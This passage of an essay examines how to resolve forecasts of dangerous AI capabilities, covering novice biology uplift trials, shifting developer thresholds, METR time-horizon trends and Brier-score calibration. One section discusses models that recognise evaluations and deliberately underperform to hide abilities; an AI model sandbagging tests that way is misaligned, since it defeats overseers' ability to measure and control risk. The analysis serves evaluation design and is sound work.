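An uplift trial comes closest to what the biology forecast is about, because novices attempt the work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a laboratory, run by the research organisation Active Site. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

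Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The team gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included supplies they didn't need. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants in the chatbot group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous conversations. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

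Before the trial began, the team registered its main outcome, which was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With chatbots | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Rate the team assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
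| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The chatbot group did no better on the main outcome, but it had higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked and finished the cell task about six days sooner. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that chatbots multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in success to more than a doubling.

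If OpenAI had defined the event as a trial in which chatbots doubled novices' success, this trial would have made the forecast false. But the trial doesn't show that chatbots can't double it, because so few people succeeded in either group that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Even if ten people had succeeded in the chatbot group and five in the other, luck alone would produce a lead at least that large about one time in seven.

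Whoever issues the warning can avoid this by choosing a task of suitable difficulty and a sensible bar. The table below shows the chance that the chatbot group's success rate reaches the bar, assuming 100 people in each group.

| Success without a model | Bar for the observed ratio | If the model is useless | If the model truly doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 2 | 13% | 55% |
| 20% | 2 | 1% | 53% |
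| 20% | 1.5 | 9% | 91% |

When a task is very hard, success rates fairly often appear to double by chance. An easier task mostly prevents this, but requiring an observed ratio of at least 2 still misses nearly half of the models that really do double success, because the observed ratio falls below the true one by chance about as often as it lands above it. Requiring a ratio of only 1.5 catches most of these models but produces more false positives. The task also can't be too easy. More than half of the internet group completed the cell task, so the chatbot group couldn't have doubled that rate even if everyone in it had succeeded.

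Active Site's planners consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but they still expected nearly three times the success rate that the internet group achieved. Anyone who plans to settle a warning this way should first run a larger pilot and set a minimum number of successes below which the result counts as unresolved.

A critic could also argue that many of Active Site's participants lacked the technical background that OpenAI's definition of a novice requires. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences, and most of the rest from the humanities. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Amazon that prevented this objection by setting a minimum and a maximum level of biology training. Participants in its biology group needed at least one college course in a subject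 such as microbiology or cell biology, but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences.

### Was it the hands or the chatbot?

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reported a reanalysis of Active Site's result that attributes more of it to the chatbots' shortcomings. Many people had taken the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The reanalysis looked at the DNA task, where participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list. That step is purely computational, so a good chatbot should be able to help.

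The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the chatbot group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most failed at the lab work. But many had asked for several fragments, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate among them was 41%, rather than the 21% calculated from the original 56.

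The higher figure may overstate the novices' lab skill, because people who chose the right fragments could also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis still shows that bad advice explains part of the failure, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat with current models could well find more uplift.

A trial's result can go out of date as newer models are released. Active Site's laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025 and its paper is dated 18 February 2026, by which time Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic, which supported a wet-lab trial, complains that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes a regular series of trials, ideally one every six months, and identifies skilled staff as a bigger constraint than money. Until such a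 series exists, a warning should state which models count and allow researchers at least six months after its window closes to report a trial they ran within it.

A trial of this kind is valuable in large part because no single party controls it. The developer supplies the model, the researchers run the study, and the outcome depends on what the participants manage to do. Funders can still influence the design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for Active Site's trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over how the team designed or ran the trial.

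### Trials on a screen

The term "uplift trial" can refer to different tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If the test is whether AI doubles novices' accuracy on computer tasks, the biology forecast was clearly true in the same month that Active Site's paper seemed to show it was false.

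Gupta and colleagues had novices write plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and asked specialists to grade them without knowing who had used a model. To separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one, the study had some participants use the model from the start and others write a plan without it, then revise it with the model the next day. Specialists sometimes rated the instructions as equal to an expert's, but by the researchers' preset criteria, only the radiological plans showed a confirmed material improvement over public tools. In biology, the study therefore supported the claim that the model gives expert-level instructions without confirming the similar-sounding claim that it makes novices' plans better.

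The comparison group matters just as much. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developer compared its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, in helping novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This is a reasonable way to judge how much releasing Beam would add to the danger, but it can't settle whether models help novices. If both models tripled a novice's chances, the comparison would show no difference. The 2021 baseline in OpenAI's High threshold avoids this problem because it stays fixed as other models improve.

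Reflection's trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. The company is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still relied on Active Site's trial for its account of uplift in laboratory tasks.

Screen trials cost less to repeat than laboratory trials and suit warnings about planning, analysis or design. Only a laboratory trial can settle a warning that novices will be able to *make* something.

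### Harm in the world

An attack would be the most convincing evidence, but it would come too late for anyone to prepare. It is also a poor measure of capability. Very few people want to start an epidemic, so a model could become able to guide a novice years before anyone tried to use it that way. After an attack, investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used a model, or whether the attacker would have succeeded without one.

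Rare events also provide little information when they don't happen. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rose from 1% to 2% a year. The chance of five years without an outbreak would fall only from 95% to 90%. Five such years would therefore be almost no help in telling whether the risk had doubled, although a trial would already have found the model to be dangerous.

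Harm is a sensible test of a warning when it happens often and leaves records. Banks count fraud losses every quarter, so a warning that AI will raise them by half within a year can be checked against the banks' own figures, though someone would still have to show that AI was the cause. Harm is also a sensible test when the warning is explicitly about attacks rather than what a model can do.

### One forecast, six verdicts

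| Event that OpenAI could have named | Verdict on 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model outperforms most virologists on a test | True |
| OpenAI treats a model as High | True |
| Models double novices' accuracy on a screen | True |
| A laboratory trial finds that models double novices' success | False |
| A laboratory trial with enough successes to detect a doubling finds one | Unresolved |
| A novice carries out an attack with a model's help | False, as far as the public knows |

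Each of these verdicts is the right answer to a different question, so a warner or critic who waits until the end of the window to choose the question can also choose the verdict.

The laboratory trial is the best choice for this forecast because "create" refers to physical work. A warner who needs an earlier signal can publish a second forecast about a test score, with its own probability, as long as nobody later counts the first forecast as correct because the second was.

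### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Poor elicitation can hide an ability, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A test can therefore rule out that a model has reached a threshold only if the testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

Novices are often poor at eliciting what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In Active Site's trial, everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots, yet 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. Participants who used the models more heavily weren't noticeably more successful at the cell task, so more use wouldn't obviously have helped, though better use might have.

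Whether participants' clumsy prompting counts as a flaw in the trial depends on the warning. If the warning is about what novices can do with a model today, clumsy prompting is part of what the trial should measure. If it is about what the model makes possible, the trial underestimates that, because people get better at using chatbots and developers build easier tools around them. Whoever issues the warning should state which claim they are making and specify the training, tools and time that participants get.

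A harder problem is a model that notices it is being tested and does worse on purpose. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control includes the example of a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed to. Anthropic says in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". When a test is used to settle a capability warning, the main risk is that the model hides an ability it has. It can't easily fake an ability unless it has seen the answers or found a way to cheat.

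If a model passes a well-guarded laboratory trial, the warning has come true. If it fails, the resolver should check, before ruling the warning false, whether the testers tried to bring out hidden ability, for example by training the model further on similar tasks, and whether the model did suspiciously worse when the setting looked like a test. If the testers didn't try to bring out hidden ability, "unresolved" is fairer than "false". The warner has to write this rule before the window opens, because otherwise they could use it to excuse every disappointing result.

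### When the threshold moves

If a warning uses a developer's threshold, the observation that would settle it can change whenever the developer rewrites that threshold. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) first set the threshold at twice the 2018–2024 pace of progress. Version 3.1 (2026) resolved an ambiguity in that wording but also changed the baseline, requiring progress to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, from July, also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained pace seen without such help.

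These changes can reverse a verdict. Suppose AI capabilities rose by 10 points a year on some scale from 2018 to 2024, the fastest sustained pace without AI's help. In 2027 they again rise by 10 points, but only because AI does much of the research. Without that help, a chip shortage would have cut the rise to 4 points.

| Version | Rise needed in a year | Does a rise of 10 points qualify? |
|---|---|---|
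| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | 20 points | No |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | 8 points | Yes, if its other conditions hold |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | 20 points | No |

Anthropic made the July change with this kind of case in mind, deciding that steady progress shouldn't count even if it would have been far slower without AI. That is a reasonable view of the threshold's purpose, but the change would have turned a successful forecast made under version 3.1 into a failed one. Since version 3.1, a model can also reach the threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, a route that version 3.0 did not include.

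A company's description of an edit doesn't show whether the edit affects a forecast. Anthropic called the update that introduced the April wording mostly a clarification, but in the same changelog it also noted "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

Version 3.3, from May 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to obtain and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one covers AI that can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could complete a project that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons now need only be at least comparable to COVID-19 in the damage they cause. Because the new threshold requires less damage but arguably more help from the AI, a model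 could cross either threshold without crossing the other. Anthropic did not change its threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds, so a forecast about novices would still apply after all of these revisions.

A warner can keep a forecast from changing when a company revises its definition by citing a specific version, such as "the threshold for automated R&D in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026", and including a copy of the wording. If the company later improves the definition, the warner can issue a second forecast under the new text while the first one runs to its deadline. The cited definition may still be vague, so if it can be read in two ways, the warner also has to say which reading applies.

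The test named in a forecast should also stay fixed, though developers have a fair objection. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped committing itself to evaluations specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. A company deciding whether a model is safe should use the best evidence it has at the time, but it should still grade an old forecast by the test the forecast named, even if a better one now exists.

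### Ability before safeguards

If a developer adds a filter that blocks every dangerous question, a trial of the ordinary product will show no uplift, however capable the underlying model is. A developer that acted on its own warning by building good safeguards would then hurt its forecasting record.

The criterion should therefore be what the model can do with its safeguards off. Active Site removed one important layer of safeguards by using models without safety classifiers. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release, and stress that their findings informed decisions about safeguards and don't describe the model Amazon's customers use.

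It is useful to know what a model can do without safeguards, even when the safeguards work. Someone who steals the model can switch off its filters, and a user may find a way past them. Hospitals and vaccine makers may also need years to prepare for a danger that only a filter is holding back. But a model's ability without safeguards is weak evidence of how risky the released product is today, so a developer should report that ability and the product's current risk separately. A headline that a model "can triple novices' success" would mislead readers if nobody outside the company could get it to do so.

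If the developer instead keeps the ability out of the model, for example by removing virology papers from its training data, the ability will not show up in a trial even with the filters off. An unconditional forecast will then have failed.

Outsiders usually can't switch off a model's safeguards, so testing without them requires the developer's cooperation. A developer that issues a warning should include a promise of access to the unfiltered model. An outside institute can't make that promise for a company, so its warning needs a fallback, such as testing the most capable model whose weights anyone can download. That model may be less capable than the best ones, which would make the forecast less likely to come true, so the institute should lower its probability accordingly.

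## How long should the window be, and when has a probability been proved wrong?

The window in a capability warning has to be long enough for people to prepare and short enough for the evidence to support a forecast. The probability is harder to check than the deadline, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

### The time that safeguards need

Suppose a hospital network needs nine months to replace vulnerable software, and is deciding whether to start now and finish in month 9, or start in three months and finish in month 12. It needs to know how likely the capability is to arrive between months 9 and 12, when only an early start would have protected it in time, so a warning about the next three months is almost useless. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the capability arrives by month 9 and a 60% chance that it arrives by month 12, the chance that it arrives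 between them is 20%. An early start also helps if the capability arrives before month 9, because it shortens the time the network is exposed.

The forecast should therefore cover at least the preparation time plus the longest delay its users are considering. These times vary widely among users. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections three months after warning that it might need them, whereas a vaccine maker may need years. A forecaster can serve both by giving probabilities for several dates.

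The window also has to leave time for the test. Active Site's laboratory work took nearly three months, so a two-month window would rule out a similar trial.

### How far ahead the evidence goes

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, and a model that succeeds is usually several times faster.

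In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. A forecaster can use this to estimate when a model will reach 167 hours, which is roughly a month of full-time work:

doublings needed = log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.63

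months needed = 2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5

| Doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | mid-July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 9.5 | early September 2027 |
| 5 months | 13 | late December 2027 |

A window ending on 31 December 2027 would cover all three dates, but only if the doubling time stays within this range, and it has already changed a great deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and its central estimate for reaching 167 hours was mid-2029. The November figures bring that date forward by nearly two years. Kwa and colleagues noted that the faster trend of 2024–2025 would put it around 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

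The pace could change again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, doublings will take less and less time. A chip shortage or a deliberate slowdown would make them take longer.

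Such changes matter much more over long periods. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach 167 hours about three weeks earlier and a 2,000-hour working year about five months earlier. METR (2026) gives a more extreme example in a January note on the limits of its measure. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up can move the predicted date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

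The trend can therefore support a forecast about a year ahead, but not a precise one for 2030. A vaccine maker that needs three years to prepare has to act on a rough forecast or find a faster way, as health ministries do by keeping vaccine in stock.

### Errors in the starting point

The 27-hour figure is also uncertain, because METR's estimates depend on how long tasks take people, which varies widely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. A model would need about 14 months to reach 167 hours if the true starting point were 12 hours, and about five months if it were 62 hours.

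A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by predicting METR's published figure. If METR overstates every task's length by the same factor, it will overstate the present and later time horizons by that factor too, and the 9.5 months will still hold. The error matters only if the forecast is about whether a model can really do a month's work.

This works only if the forecast names the version of METR's task set. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

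Some doublings can be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch could make later progress look more certain than it is.

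AI capabilities may also improve beyond what the test can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The November figures come from new, harder tasks, but a 167-hour result would require tasks that take people a month or more. METR would have to pay experts to attempt them or rely on estimates. A forecaster who isn't sure anyone will build such tasks should choose a nearer milestone, such as 60 hours.

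### Why a time horizon is not a danger threshold

Kwa and colleagues chose a time horizon of one month (167 working hours) partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. They wrote that they could not rule out that a model with this time horizon could cause catastrophic harm. That is a good reason to watch for such a model, but it doesn't show that 167 hours is dangerous or 100 hours is safe.

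METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. Even a 167-hour time horizon in software would give almost no information about whether a model could help a novice grow cells.

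The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a gap of this size takes about two doublings to close. At the November pace, that adds seven to nine months, so models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks between April and June 2028. An attacker who can try a hundred times may manage with far less than 50%, while one who would be caught after a single failure may need much more than 80%.

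Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

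But dangerous projects might not require a long time horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, observes that people can split a month-long project into parts far more easily than an hour-long one. A team of AI agents might then finish a project that none of them could do alone. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

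A time horizon is more useful as a threshold when it is measured on the dangerous activity itself. The 40-hour cyber tier in METR's example framework, for instance, is close to a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. If models' time horizon in cyber offence were 27 hours, the same as in software, they would reach the tier in about two months at the November pace. If it were a quarter of that, they would take about nine months. Using the software figure for cyber offence could therefore, by itself, make a forecast wrong by seven months.

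### Making the windows agree

A reader who sees "50% within 12 months" may want to know the chance within six. If the chance is the same every month, the formula is

P(*t* months) = 1 − (1 − P(12 months))^(*t* ÷ 12)

This gives 29% within 6 months and 75% within 24. The second year adds 25 percentage points, not 50, because its 50% chance applies only if the event didn't happen in the first year.

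Readers can use this kind of arithmetic to check whether a warner's statements are consistent. If a company gives a 50% chance within 6 months in one document and a 50% chance within 12 months in another, the two together imply that the capability has no chance of first arriving between months 6 and 12.

A constant monthly chance suits events that can happen at any time without build-up. But a capability that follows a trend is very unlikely to arrive while models are far below the required level, and becomes much more likely as they approach it. The table compares a constant chance with two invented forecasts based on the estimate of 9.5 months.

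| Capability arrives within | Same chance every month | The trend continues | 20% chance that the trend breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 6 months | 35% | 10% | 8% |
| 9.5 months | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 15 months | 67% | 90% | 72% |
| 24 months | 83% | over 99% | 80% |

If the hospital network knew only that there was a 50% chance within 9.5 months and assumed the chance was the same each month, it would prepare for a 20% risk in the next three months, when the actual risk is close to zero. It would also underestimate the total risk through month 15.

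Percentiles prevent this mistake because they show how the probability is spread over time. If the trend continues, the forecaster would give 6 months as the 10th percentile, 9.5 as the 50th and 15 as the 90th. If the trend has a 20% chance of breaking down, the 50th percentile moves to between 10 and 11 months, and there is no 90th percentile within two years. The forecaster should report that there is none, because inventing a date would hide the possibility that the capability won't arrive.

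Percentiles also let the forecaster work out in advance how the forecast should change if the capability doesn't appear. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the trend will break down and an 8% chance that it will continue but the capability will take longer than 15 months. If 15 months pass without the capability, the chance that the trend has broken down rises to 20 ÷ 28, or about 71%. If the forecast had instead assumed a constant monthly chance, those 15 months wouldn't change the outlook.

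Signs that a forecast is wrong can appear before its deadline. At the November pace, METR should measure a time horizon of about 71 hours five months later, in April 2027. If the best model then reaches only 35 hours, the forecast of 167 hours by September is probably wrong, and the hospital network can reconsider its plans. The forecast should still stay on the record until its window closes.

### Grading a single forecast

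One unmet 70% warning refutes little, since three in ten should fail anyway, but it can contribute to a score. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, gives each forecast a penalty:

Brier score = (*p* − outcome)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% warning scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The last column below shows the average score if the true chance is 70%.

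| Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the lowest average. This holds for any true chance *q*, because the average penalty equals

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating the danger and playing it down both worsen the expected score. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

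Some scoring rules that look just as reasonable aren't proper. If the penalty were simply the gap between *p* and the outcome, an honest 70% forecast would have an average penalty of 0.42, but a 100% forecast would average only 0.30. A forecaster who wanted a good score would therefore report every 70% warning as 100%.

A proper scoring rule doesn't make forecasters honest if they care more about something else than about their score. A company that fears blame for missing a danger might say 90% when it believes 70%, and accept the worse score. But its readers would eventually see that far fewer than nine in ten of those warnings came true.

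### Testing calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of their 70% forecasts come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a warner has made ten independent 70% forecasts, and readers agree beforehand to judge the warner poorly calibrated if four or fewer come true. The table shows how often three kinds of warner would fail this test.

| How often the warner's 70% forecasts really come true | Chance of four or fewer hits in ten |
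|---|---|
| 70% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 20% | 97% |

Ten forecasts are enough to expose someone who exaggerates wildly, but most mild exaggerators would go undetected. It takes more than 80 forecasts to distinguish a warner who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time.

The forecasts must also be reasonably independent. If someone uses METR's trend to predict that three companies' models will cross a threshold by December, a break in the trend could make all three predictions fail together, and the three failures would be little more evidence than one.

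Calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In the earlier example, the institute considered 40 pairings of a capability and a window, and the events happened in 6 of them, or 15%. A forecaster who gave 15% for every pairing would have been perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used those forecasts to decide which danger to prepare for first. Suppose instead that the institute had given 40% for the ten pairings it warned about, four of which happened, and about 7% for the other 30, two of which happened. It would have been equally well calibrated and much more helpful. Its average Brier score would have been 0.107, better than the 0.128 from always saying 15%.

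### How much trust to withdraw

A reader can't wait for 80 forecasts before deciding whether to listen to someone's warnings. The reader can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much each outcome should count.

Suppose a warner is either calibrated, so that their 70% warnings come true 70% of the time, or an alarmist, whose 70% warnings come true only 20% of the time. A reader starts out 80% sure that the warner is calibrated. Then a 70% warning fails. The chance that the warner is calibrated and the warning fails is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The chance that the warner is an alarmist and the warning fails is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The reader should now be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.16) = 60% sure that the warner is calibrated.

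| Unmet 70% warnings in a row | Trust that the warner is calibrated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 17% |

The reader should still think the warner is more likely than not to be calibrated after one failed warning, but should strongly doubt it after three. A success counts for more than a failure in this example, because alarmists are seldom right. If one warning fails and the next comes true, the reader's trust rises from 60% to 84%, slightly higher than where it began.

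The results depend on what kind of unreliable warner the reader suspects. If the reader suspects a mild exaggerator, whose 70% warnings come true half the time, three unmet warnings reduce trust only to 46%. Readers who disagree about a warner after the same three failures may simply have started with different suspicions. The calculation is only a guide to how people should update, and real audiences may react quite differently.

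### Warnings about rare events

Many of the most serious warnings have low probabilities, so they will usually go unmet even if the stated probability is exactly right.

Suppose a calibrated warner's 10% warnings come true 10% of the time, and an alarmist's come true 1% of the time. The calibrated warner's warnings then go unmet 90% of the time and the alarmist's 99%, so one unmet warning does little to distinguish them. A reader who starts out 80% confident that a warner is calibrated should still be about 71% confident after five unmet warnings. It would take 31 unmet warnings, or 31 years at one a year, to reduce that confidence as much as three unmet 70% warnings did.

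A single success would raise trust from 80% to about 98%, but nobody wants to wait for an epidemic to verify a warning. Testing the warnings with the Brier score would be no quicker. If the true chance is 1%, a warner who always says 10% has an average penalty of about 0.018, compared with 0.010 for one who always says 1%. Over a few years, luck would easily hide such a small difference.

To be testable, a rare-event warning needs to come with many related forecasts about nearer and more likely events. Suppose an institute gives a 10% chance that a laboratory trial will find by December that a model doubles novices' success, and thinks this will happen only if two earlier events happen first. It could publish the whole chain:

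| Event | Deadline | Probability if the previous events happened |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves a stated share of the hardest laboratory planning questions | April | 60% |
| A pilot study finds that novices finish an early task faster with the model | August | 50% |
| The full trial finds that the model doubles novices' success | December | 33% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 10%. If the April event doesn't happen, the institute has to lower its December forecast to almost zero, and the later forecasts lapse. If it does happen, the December forecast rises to about 17%. Either way, readers learn something in April, and they can see which step the institute misjudged. The Pinatubo team's probability tree had a similar structure.

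An institute that published such chains for several dangers could have a record of dozens of forecasts within a few years. The nearer forecasts test its judgement about capabilities, and it might be good at predicting test scores but bad at predicting what attackers will do, so readers should trust its estimates of actual harm less. But if it is often wrong about the early steps, there is little reason to believe its figure for the last one.

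### Extending a deadline

When someone renews a warning that didn't come true by its deadline, the renewal has to count as a separate forecast, and the original has to be scored as unmet.

Suppose a warner gives a 70% chance for 2027, repeats it for 2028 and again for 2029, and the capability arrives in 2029. If the warner could move the deadline each time, the record would show one successful forecast with a score of 0.09. Scored separately, the three forecasts average (0.49 + 0.49 + 0.09) ÷ 3, or about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 the warner would have received for saying 50% every year. Separate scoring also counts the 2027 and 2028 warnings, which could have led a hospital to pay for emergency measures in years when the capability didn't arrive.

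A forecaster may be right to repeat the same probability after a warning fails. If METR measured a time horizon of 150 hours at the end of 2027, a forecaster who had predicted 167 would have good reason to give more than 70% for 2028. If progress had stopped at 50 hours, the new probability should probably be much lower. The renewed warning should state what the forecaster learned from the failure, because otherwise readers have reason to suspect that the evidence never mattered.

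Rolling windows can count the same outcome more than once. Suppose a warner says every month that there is a 50% chance "within the next 12 months". By the end of the second year, 13 of these forecasts have reached their deadlines. If nothing has happened, all 13 have failed, but most of them cover nearly the same period. It is fairer to count two failures, one for each separate year. Similarly, a single event that falls inside 12 overlapping windows shouldn't count as 12 successes.

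Forecasters often change their minds before the deadline, and they should when the evidence changes. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would show on METR's software tasks at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5 to 66), and Cotra guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of 27 hours was much closer to the January median than to the March guess, although it came from different tasks. We can compare the two forecasts only because the January one stayed on record.

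Lifland and colleagues made a similar change in November 2026. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If it arrives in 2028, it will have met the earlier deadline and missed the later one, and the record should include both results.

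A scorer can handle such revisions by weighting each probability by how long it stood. Suppose a warner gives 30% for the first nine months of a year and 90% for the last three, and the event happens on the last day. Scoring only the final forecast would give 0.01, which is nearly perfect. Weighting by time gives 0.75 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.01, or 0.37. The worse score is fair because a hospital that needed nine months to prepare had to rely on the 30%.

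Warnings without dates should expire too. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's November stock-market filing, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Cotra thought the company had already met it. A regulator or a newspaper could by default treat an undated warning as lapsed after six months unless the warner renews it. This wouldn't make the original statement a forecast, but it would stop people from citing it years later as if it were still current.

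## How have dated forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities turned out?

Some dated forecasts about dangerous AI capabilities have now reached their deadlines, and others came true early. Forecasters mostly underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but they expected chatbots to help novices in a laboratory much sooner than a trial could show. Whether a warning of serious harm came true usually depends on which event the reader judges it by.

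### Biological misuse in two to three years

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems could already fill in some of the difficult steps in using biology to cause harm, though incompletely and unreliably (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years, or roughly July 2025 to July 2026, they would "fill in all the missing pieces" if appropriate guardrails were not in place.

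Amodei based the timing on growth rates. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. That was good evidence that models would improve a great deal, but Amodei gave no figure for how much improvement the missing steps required, and a date can't be calculated from the growth rates without one.

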